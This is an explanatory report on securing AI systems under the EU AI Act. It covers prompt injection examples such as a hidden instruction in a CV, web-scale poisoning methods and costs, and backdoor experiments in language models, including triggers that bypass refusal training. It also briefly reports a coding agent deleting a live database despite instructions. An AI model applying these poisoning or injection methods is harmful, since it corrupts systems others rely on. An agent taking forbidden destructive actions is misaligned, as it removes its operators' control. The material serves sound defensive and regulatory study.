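# Securing AI systems against data poisoning, model inversion and prompt injection under the EU AI Act

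## How an AI system is built and run, and what the AI Act covers

AI security is the branch of computer security concerned with systems that learn their behaviour from data. These systems have the ordinary weaknesses of software, such as unpatched servers and stolen passwords. Attackers can also tamper with the data a model learns from, extract information about that data from the finished model, or manipulate the model through the text or images it receives in use. In the European Union, AI security is now also a legal matter under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission describes the Act in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as the world's first comprehensive AI law.

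Four attacks need a definition at the start. Data poisoning means altering or planting training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Model inversion means reconstructing features of the training data from a trained model's outputs or parameters. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a language model's input so that it acts against its intended use. Model evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, for instance so that a car's camera system takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The standard catalogue of such attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort them by the stage at which the attacker strikes and by what the attacker controls. (Their nearest term to model inversion is "data reconstruction".)

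### From design to retirement

An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights, and nobody sets those by hand. In a neural network, the usual kind of model today, the weights are the strengths of the connections between layers of simple processing units. Training sets them. The training program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right one (the "loss"), shifts the weights slightly to shrink that error, and repeats. Written out, with n examples x₁ … xₙ and right answers y₁ … yₙ, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

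(1/n) · Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f_θ is the model with those weights. The formula already shows why the data is a security problem. Anyone who supplies some of the n examples has a hand in the weights. And since training pushes the loss down on these particular examples, the finished model tends to fit them better than it fits other data, which leaves a trace of them behind.

An attacker has few targets at the design stage, but the developer's choices at this point determine how many there will be later. The developer chooses which data to gather and whether to train a new model or adapt somebody else's. Cost often decides whether to train or adapt. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many products are therefore built on a small number of large models, and a flaw in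 one of these models can spread to all the products that use it.

Next, developers and hired data workers collect raw examples, clean them, remove duplicates and harmful material, and often attach labels, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. For large models, the raw data comes from all over the internet. An attacker may be able to tamper with the data at this stage without breaking into anything, by publishing a page that the developer's crawler later picks up or by doing some of the labelling. The AI Act classifies data by its use, as the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Training data is used to fit the model's parameters, validation data helps the developer tune the learning process, and testing data provides an independent check before the system goes on the market. An attacker with access to both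 the training and testing data could hide the tampering.

Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting the next piece of a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller, selected dataset. A hospital supplier might use a large set of radiological images, while a chatbot developer might reward the model for the kind of answer that human raters prefer in comparisons. Anyone who supplies these images or ratings can also poison the model.

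During training, an attacker can tamper with the training code and the model's weights as well as the data. Tampering with the model or a pre-trained component, rather than the data, is called model poisoning. It matters most to those who download models trained by strangers and to those who use federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one model by sending updates to a central server. Any participant can send a doctored update.

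Developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet the specification. Testing can miss a backdoor, which is behaviour planted by an attacker that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include, so it will not reveal the backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

A tested model is still not a product. Developers combine it with an interface, filters, access to the web and other software, and the whole is the AI system. The usual illustration is OpenAI's GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window and much else. In systems built on language models, three additions widen the attacker's options:

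- A system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer, which the system typically places ahead of whatever the user types. It might tell a shop's chatbot to discuss only orders and returns.
- Retrieval means that the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and hands them to the model along with it. The model can then use facts that it never saw in training.
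- An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps with the help of tools such as a browser, a memory or a command line. It can send the email as well as draft it.

Engineers call each run of a trained model on new input "inference". During inference, a language model receives the system prompt, the user's question, the retrieved passages and the results of its tools together as text. Vassilev and colleagues explain that many of the security problems in these applications arise because data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. In indirect prompt injection, someone who controls a retrieved document or a web page that an agent opens writes instructions into it, without needing direct access to the system. Those instructions can do more when the agent has more tools.

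Deployment also lets outsiders query the model. Anyone with an account can use its answers to search for inputs that it gets wrong, to reconstruct training data, or to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training set (membership inference). How much an outsider can learn depends partly on how the model is released. A developer who offers access only through an online interface can limit and log queries. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can download the whole model, examine it directly, and query it without those controls.

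Not every AI system is vulnerable to all of these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues observed in 2025 that predictive AI, which sorts or scores things instead of writing text, still made up most industrial applications. A model that scores loan applications from a table of figures has no system prompt and reads no instructions, so it can't be attacked through prompt injection, but poisoning, inversion and evasion all remain possible. This difference matters under the AI Act because its high-risk class includes both kinds of system.

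After release, developers monitor the system's performance, collect user feedback, and often fine-tune the system again or update the documents it draws on. Each update brings back the security risks of an earlier stage. For example, when feedback is used for training, users are writing some of the training data. Retiring the system ends the service but may not end the exposure, because a copy of the weights left on an old server or with a customer still contains any information it held about the people in the training data.

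### Which systems and which companies the Act covers

The Act defines an AI system, in part, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. Most systems that fit this definition face no duties under the Act, and the Commission estimated their share at 85% when it prepared its proposal. The Act bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on systems such as chatbots, and places its heaviest requirements on high-risk AI systems.

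An AI system can be classed as high-risk on two grounds. The first is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A provider can keep a listed system out of the high-risk class by documenting an assessment that it poses no significant risk and registering the system. The second ground is that the system is a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party safety assessment. Such products include medical devices and lifts.

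Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. In *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation from the Commission's AI Office, Jugel concludes that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is by definition not safe under the Act.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which others build systems on. It treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. One product can therefore fall under both these rules and the rules for high-risk systems, with one company responsible for the model and another for the system built around it.

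The Act divides most of its duties between two roles. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and an employer who uses the tool is the deployer. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output in the EU. It does not cover purely personal use, systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems that serve only scientific research. It also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk.

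The Act also excludes research and development before a system goes on the market. Data poisoning happens during development but is still within the Act's scope, because the requirements apply to the system on sale and Article 10 covers the quality of the data sets used to develop it.

### The timetable after July 2026

The AI Act now applies in stages, and its high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

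| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definitions and most prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties; start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 |

In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the legislators give late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as main reasons for the delay. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements such as those in Article 15 before there was an agreed way to show compliance. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), points out that the extra time does not materially reduce the work.

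Besides moving dates, the amendment banned AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. It also eased paperwork for smaller companies and gave the AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. Two other changes affect security. Machinery moved to Section B of Annex I, which already included civil aviation. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in that section, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough to justify limiting particular duties, which may include those in Article 15.

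Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that a provider placed on the market before the high-risk duties apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before that date may keep selling identical units without new obligations or certification. A company could therefore put a recruitment tool with weak protection against prompt injection on the market in November 2027 and still be selling it lawfully under these rules in 2031.

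Some of the most sensitive systems fall under the exceptions. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. *Article 111* sets a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems in the field of freedom, security and justice, if they were in place before 2 August 2027. Providers of general-purpose models from before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act's prohibitions have no such grace period. The European Commission's question-and-answer page gives an older cut-off of 2 August 2026 and a December 2030 deadline for public authorities, but the regulation is the binding text.

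It is harder to say how much change is "significant", a term Article 3 does not define. The nearest term it does define is "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system in the grace period may never have had such an assessment, in which case there is no baseline for judging whether a change was foreseen. This is a particular problem for security, because fixing a newly discovered weakness may involve retraining the model or rebuilding the way it handles documents, and the provider then has to consider whether the fix itself brings the system under the full set of duties.

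## How attacks on AI systems differ from attacks on ordinary software

Some security specialists argue that AI needs its own security discipline, because trained models fail in ways that methods developed for ordinary programs do not catch. Others reply that an AI system is still software on a server, and that attackers mostly break in by the same methods as before. ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies, takes a middle position. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, but sets separate requirements because AI has "distinct differences" from traditional software. The argument for a separate discipline has four premises, some much stronger than others.

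### Attackers can change behaviour without touching code

To change what an ordinary program does, an attacker usually has to change its code. Companies therefore restrict who can edit the code, record every change and have a second person review it.

Code review does not catch data poisoning, which leaves the code as the developers wrote it. Inspecting the model's weights helps little, because no single number among billions corresponds to a rule that a reviewer could recognise as wrong. ETSI's standard warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to document where their public training data came from, preferably with the web address and time of collection, so that they can later check whether a reported attack affected their data.

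Ordinary programs depend on data too. Someone who alters a payroll program's tax tables changes everyone's pay without touching the code, but an auditor can read the tables and find the wrong row. When a language model is trained on much of the public web, nobody can read all the training data, and strangers wrote most of it. The difference is much smaller for a model that a hospital trains on a few thousand of its own records, since protecting those records is close to protecting any other database.

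### Language models do not separate instructions from data

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose a shop's website pastes the order number a customer types into a SQL query. In a SQL injection attack, the customer types characters that end the order number and begin a new command, which the database then runs. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites.

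Parameterised queries solved the problem of SQL injection. The program first sends the database a query with a blank in it, and the database works out the structure of the command from that query alone. The program then sends the customer's text separately, as a value for the blank, so the database cannot treat it as a command, whatever the customer types. The defence works however an attack is worded, because the program doesn't have to recognise the attack.

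David C thinks prompt injection's resemblance to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same fix to work. A database engine treats commands differently from values, whereas a language model processes everything as a sequence of tokens (pieces of text) and predicts the next one. Developers can label a document as data, but the labels are also tokens, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV, and the model may do so.

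David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the harm, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

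A fooled model has no effect until ordinary code acts on its output, and programmers have long known not to execute untrusted text. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Langroid, a toolkit for building language-model applications. An attacker could get the model to write a malicious expression, which the program then evaluated as code. This could give the attacker control of the whole machine. Refusing to evaluate the expression would prevent the takeover even if the model were still fooled. Of the 41 flaws the study found that an attacker could exploit only through a language model, 20 involved running code or expressions the model had written.

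This defence fails when the harmful output is of a kind the system is supposed to produce. The recruiter's system has to return a score, and no check on the output can distinguish a score the applicant earned from one the hidden sentence produced. The premise therefore holds, but how much damage an attack does depends heavily on conventional programming.

### A flaw in a model has no faulty line to patch

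A programmer who finds a missing check in ordinary software can add it, write a test that fails without it, and send the fix to every customer. A model's weakness is a tendency to get some share of inputs wrong, with no single location to fix, so researchers measure how often the model errs. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), a model is usually considered resistant to evasion if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of maliciously altered test inputs.

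A percentage that sounds good can be poor security, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

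Clean test results have limits because attackers look for attacks that the tests left out. If a tester draws n attacks at random from some collection and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate for that collection is below about 3/n, or one in a thousand after 3,000 tests. This bound doesn't cover attacks outside the collection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a well-known demonstration, examined nine defences against evasion that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. Some only disrupted the gradient, the mathematical signal that standard attacks follow when altering an input. New attacks designed to work despite this disruption got past seven of the nine.

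Testing cannot prove that a large ordinary program or an AI model is free of flaws, but a known flaw is harder to fix reliably in a model. A code fix can close a known hole completely, while retraining makes a known attack less likely to work and may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. ETSI's standard reflects this by requiring security patches only "where possible", requiring contingency plans for when they are not, and advising developers to test a major update as if it were a new model.

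Even the code around a model may be harder to repair than ordinary software. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of automated repair tools and models on a set of flaws, with some combinations using GPT-5.2-Codex, which has since been superseded. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, so they either broke something the software was meant to do or left the attack working. The experiment did not include human programmers, who might do better.

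### Normal answers can reveal secrets

In a conventional breach, someone gets access they should not have, perhaps with a stolen password. But a customer can reconstruct training data from a model's answers using only the access they are entitled to, and the access log will show only ordinary use of the service. ETSI's standard therefore requires developers to protect the training data and also advises them to check whether users could reconstruct it from the model's outputs.

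Statisticians have long known that published results can reveal private data. Suppose a company publishes the average salary in a department of ten people as €50,000, and after one person leaves it publishes an average of €49,000 for the remaining nine. Anyone can work out that the leaver earned 10 × 50,000 − 9 × 49,000 = €59,000, without access to the payroll. This kind of leak is new to application security, but some of the defences against it come from statistics.

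It is not clear whether outsiders can often exploit weaknesses in AI systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the six most studied attacks on AI with the practices of 271 industrial practitioners. Each attack's assumptions held for some real systems, but research often assumed the attacker had information that is seldom available outside a laboratory.

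### What attackers have exploited so far

The best-known statement of the opposing case is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper from before the spread of language-model products. It argued that attackers use simple tactics to subvert machine-learning systems, and that security teams had therefore not prioritised defences against the sophisticated attacks in the literature. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) still reports relatively few documented incidents in operation, and that attackers strongly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise. It offers no new evidence for that preference, though, citing studies from 2023 and 2024, one of them by Apruzzese and colleagues.

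Prompt injection is both simple and specific to AI systems. It does not require the attacker to compute gradients, and anyone who can write a sentence can attempt it.

AI systems can have ordinary security weaknesses. In 2025 security researchers gained access to McHire, the AI hiring platform used by McDonald's, through a test account whose username and password were both "123456". The account had no second login factor, according to ISACA's *Avoiding AI Pitfalls in 2026*. The platform held millions of job applications. In 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models, within 36 hours, according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026). They targeted databases containing keys to the companies' accounts with AI providers.

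Surveys give a more mixed picture. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) breaks down security incidents involving AI models and applications by type. Tenable's *How Rapid AI Adoption Is Creating an Exposure Gap* draws on a survey of 1,025 IT and security professionals, conducted with the Cloud Security Alliance. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) summarises results from 602 breached organisations.

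| Survey | Ordinary causes | AI-specific causes |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | Supply chain, including apps, APIs and plug-ins: 30% | Model inversion 24%, evasion 21%, prompt injection 17%, data poisoning 15% |
| Tenable, 2025 | Exploited vulnerabilities 21%, insiders 18% | AI model flaws 19% |
| IBM, 2026 | Connected APIs, apps and plug-ins 27%, cloud misconfiguration 27% | None among the most common causes |

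(An API is an interface through which one program calls another.)

The 2025 IBM figures are the best evidence that these attacks are not all ordinary hacking, but they are self-reported, and respondents could choose several answers. So many companies probably could not have identified model inversion, which may leave only normal-looking queries behind. The samples are also small. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* puts the AI-related share at 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. That is about 126 of the 602 organisations, so each 27% in the table represents about 34 organisations. Both IBM and Tenable sell security products.

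IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) traces many of these breaches to weaknesses in the surrounding environment and reports that 92% of the organisations affected lacked proper access controls for AI. It also reports that model inversion and prompt injection were the most expensive types of incident, with average losses of $6.07 million and $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general. AI-specific attacks may therefore matter more than their frequency suggests.

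Vulnerability databases provide stronger evidence that most flaws are ordinary software flaws. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used with language models, and five researchers examined them by hand. Of these, 41 (1.4%) needed a language model somewhere in the attack, and more than half of those 41 were rated "critical", the highest severity.

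The labels in vulnerability databases can hide the model's part in an attack. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 security advisories published on GitHub and found no new class of coding error. When they reclassified a sample of 100 by the risks specific to language-model applications, 18 involved prompt injection and 37 fitted more than one category. The advisory format has no field for whether a model was involved. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make a program run malicious code, the database may record only "code injection", which looks like an ordinary software flaw. A model's susceptibility to poisoning or inversion may not get an entry, because there is no defective line of code to report.

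*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and separates actual harm from demonstrations. Of the 110 attacks or attempts seen in the wild, 92 caused harm, compared with 5 of the 285 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. Much of what the public hears about attacks on agents therefore concerns what researchers have shown to be possible. The registry does not show how often agents are attacked, because it has no count of agents in use and companies seldom publicise successful defences. It also contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused harm. In one, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing.

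*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that 66% dealt with manipulated inputs, including prompt injection, and only 4.7% with tool misuse, code injection and escapes from restricted environments.

This evidence suggests that attackers will target a company's AI system through exposed keys or insecure plug-ins more often than through poisoned datasets, though the available counts are too poor to show how much more often. This complicates compliance with the AI Act because the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity does not cover conventional security.

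### How far conventional controls carry over

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information, integrity means nobody can improperly alter it, and availability means authorised users can reach the system when they need it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, maps eleven major attacks on AI to these properties. Model inversion threatens confidentiality, while poisoning and evasion mainly threaten integrity. Prompt injection can threaten all three, depending on what the attacked system can do.

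Access control is the main conventional protection for confidentiality. It works for datasets, weights and query interfaces, though IBM's 92% figure suggests that many companies have yet to adopt it. However, it can't restrict access to individual records within a trained model. A hospital can let only its cancer specialists open cancer records, but a model trained on all the hospital's records has no separate permission for each one, so anyone allowed to query the model can see whatever its answers disclose. Retrieval is easier to protect because the system can check a user's permissions before passing a document to the model. Secrets that only some users may see are therefore safer in a document store than in the training data.

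Engineers use digital signatures and hashes to protect integrity. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing the file changes the fingerprint. ETSI's standard requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can detect a swapped or altered file, including one with hidden malicious code. But a signature protects only against changes made after signing. If an attacker poisoned the training data beforehand, the developer will sign a model with a backdoor, and the signature will be valid. Signing also does little to prevent prompt injection in a system that has to read CVs or emails from strangers.

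Least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the permissions it needs, is more useful there. David C relays a simple version from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model reading a stranger's email would then have no access to company files. This makes the assistant less useful, since people want it to read an outside email and answer it from those files. The rule also does not protect the recruiter's system, where the harm is a wrong score and there is no privilege to remove.

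Protecting availability requires the fewest new ideas. Query limits protect an AI service from floods of requests and slow attackers who need many queries to learn about a model. Pustozerova and colleagues list "sloth attacks" among the AI-specific threats. These inputs make a model do far more computation than usual, so a provider also has to limit the computation each request can cause.

Logging helps with all three properties. David C recommends considering full records of a language model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and a run of failed calls can reveal them early. These records help less against inversion, where each query may look harmless, or against poisoning that happened months before the system went into service. Attacks on agents can also unfold over many steps, so Pustozerova and colleagues want records of what an agent reads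 from and writes to its memory, which the AI Act's logging rules do not specifically require. They add that the Act's minimum retention period of six months could end before anyone notices an attack planted gradually.

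## Data poisoning

Attackers poison training data to cause general degradation, targeted errors or backdoors. General degradation makes the model worse at everything, for instance until a company gives up on its spam filter. A targeted error makes the model misread one particular input, such as a single photograph or malicious file, without changing the rest of its behaviour. A backdoor works on any input that contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, who can use it repeatedly, even on inputs that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Ordinary tests tend to reveal general degradation because the scores fall, but they usually miss targeted errors and backdoors.

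### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

The attacker's problem is wrapped around the developer's search for the weights with the lowest training loss:

choose P, with at most k examples, to minimise A(θ*(P))

where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises Σ loss(f_θ(x), y) over all (x, y) in D ∪ P

D is the clean training data. The attacker controls only P, a set of at most k poisoned examples. The victim trains on both sets together, written D ∪ P. Each example pairs an input x with an answer y, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. θ*(P) denotes the weights after training on D ∪ P. A is the attacker's loss, which falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants.

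The attacker's aim determines A:

| Aim | Attacker's loss A |
|---|---|
| General degradation | Minus the model's average loss on ordinary inputs |
| Targeted error | loss(f_θ(x₀), y₀), for one chosen input x₀ and a wrong answer y₀ |
| Backdoor | Average of loss(f_θ(x with trigger), y₀) + loss(f_θ(x), y), over ordinary inputs x with right answers y |

The second term in the backdoor row keeps the attack hidden, because it penalises the attacker whenever the model gets an ordinary input wrong.

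This problem is very hard to solve exactly because evaluating a single choice of P takes a complete training run, which can last months for a large language model. Most experiments on such models therefore use poisoned documents that follow a simple pattern, rather than searching for the most effective ones. A cleverer attacker might need fewer documents than these experiments used.

### From support vector machines to backdoors

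Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a good way to approximate the most damaging poisoned example for a support vector machine, a simple model that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the examples near the boundary determine where it lies, so one well-placed example can move it. Their method copies a real example, gives the copy the wrong label, and shifts it step by step in the direction that most increases the model's loss. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, clearly more than a mislabelled image that had not been shifted.

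The method assumes that the attacker knows the training data. Biggio and colleagues call this generally unrealistic, but suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead. A hundred images is also a tiny dataset.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines backdoors in neural networks. The attacker is either a company that trains a model for a customer or someone who uploads a ready-made model for others to download. The customer tests the model on private data and rejects it if its accuracy is too low, so the backdoor must not harm normal performance. In the main example, a classifier of US street signs mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point.

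Model evasion can cause the same mistake, but the attacker has to find a pattern that happens to fool a model trained without tampering. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first and can choose something inconspicuous. Gu and colleagues also retrained the backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, and it performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. A customer who adapts a downloaded model can therefore inherit part of its backdoor.

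A malicious trainer is much more powerful than an attacker who can only plant data, because the trainer can change the training procedure or set the weights by hand, both of which are forms of model poisoning. Judging whether a stranger could do something similar to a model trained on the web requires knowing how the stranger's data would get into the training set.

### How outsiders reach web-scale data

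*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines two ways to poison a training dataset. The first exploits the fact that many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, and users must download the images themselves. Some of the domains have since expired. Anyone who buys one can choose which images later users download from it, while the captions in the list stay the same.

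At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. The researchers bought some of the domains themselves, served no images from them, and recorded who requested the images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

They then tested whether such images would do harm, using a private copy of the dataset. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing ones whose captions suited the attack and whose domains cost at most $1,000 in total. The attack aimed to make the model assign one chosen picture to the wrong category, and it worked 60% of the time. In a second test, the poisoned model led an image filter to flag a harmless picture as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts.

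The second attack relies on timing. Wikipedia bars crawlers from copying its live site and instead publishes complete copies, which developers use for training. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is online at the moment of copying stays in that copy permanently. The copying process went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records of edits and reversals that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Account bans and limits on editing would lower this figure considerably. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

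Wikipedia makes up only a small part of the text that language models train on, and most of the rest comes from ordinary websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach those through public comment sections. A comment has to pass several hurdles before it becomes training data, and they estimated each one:

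0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments. Of the comments planted there, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success, so placing 250 poisoned documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. At the same rates, an attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need about 6,300 comments, provided that the crawler visited those pages and no moderator deleted the comments.

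These figures come from a simulation that used one openly documented filtering process, and large developers may filter more strictly. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements, none of which got into the training text.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would have made the largest models the safest, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption by training language models from scratch.

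The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The researchers trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in total.

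Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. It was meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, models of every size ended training with increases above 200, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them.

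The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. For a model with N parameters that trains on 20 × N tokens, the poisoned share is

420,000 / (20 × N) = 21,000 / N

and it falls in proportion as the model grows. The last column shows how many such documents an attacker would need if success really did depend on reaching 0.1%:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
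|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For the largest model, the old assumption overstated the attacker's work about 600 times.

Clean data probably fails to dilute the poison because the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so even billions of clean tokens don't make the model unlearn its learned response to the phrase. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share with a different backdoor, which made an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German.

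The experiment was limited to models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not put the 72 models through the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. It also tested a behaviour that is easy to plant, producing gibberish. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety rules.

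Even the constancy may be only approximate. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which sensitivity to poison depended on both model size and how far training had progressed. Souly and colleagues, however, had found one model about equally easy to poison at three stages of training when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was fixed.

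### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so each poisoned example makes up a larger share, but here too the share seems to matter little. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. When they planted the switch to German in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time.

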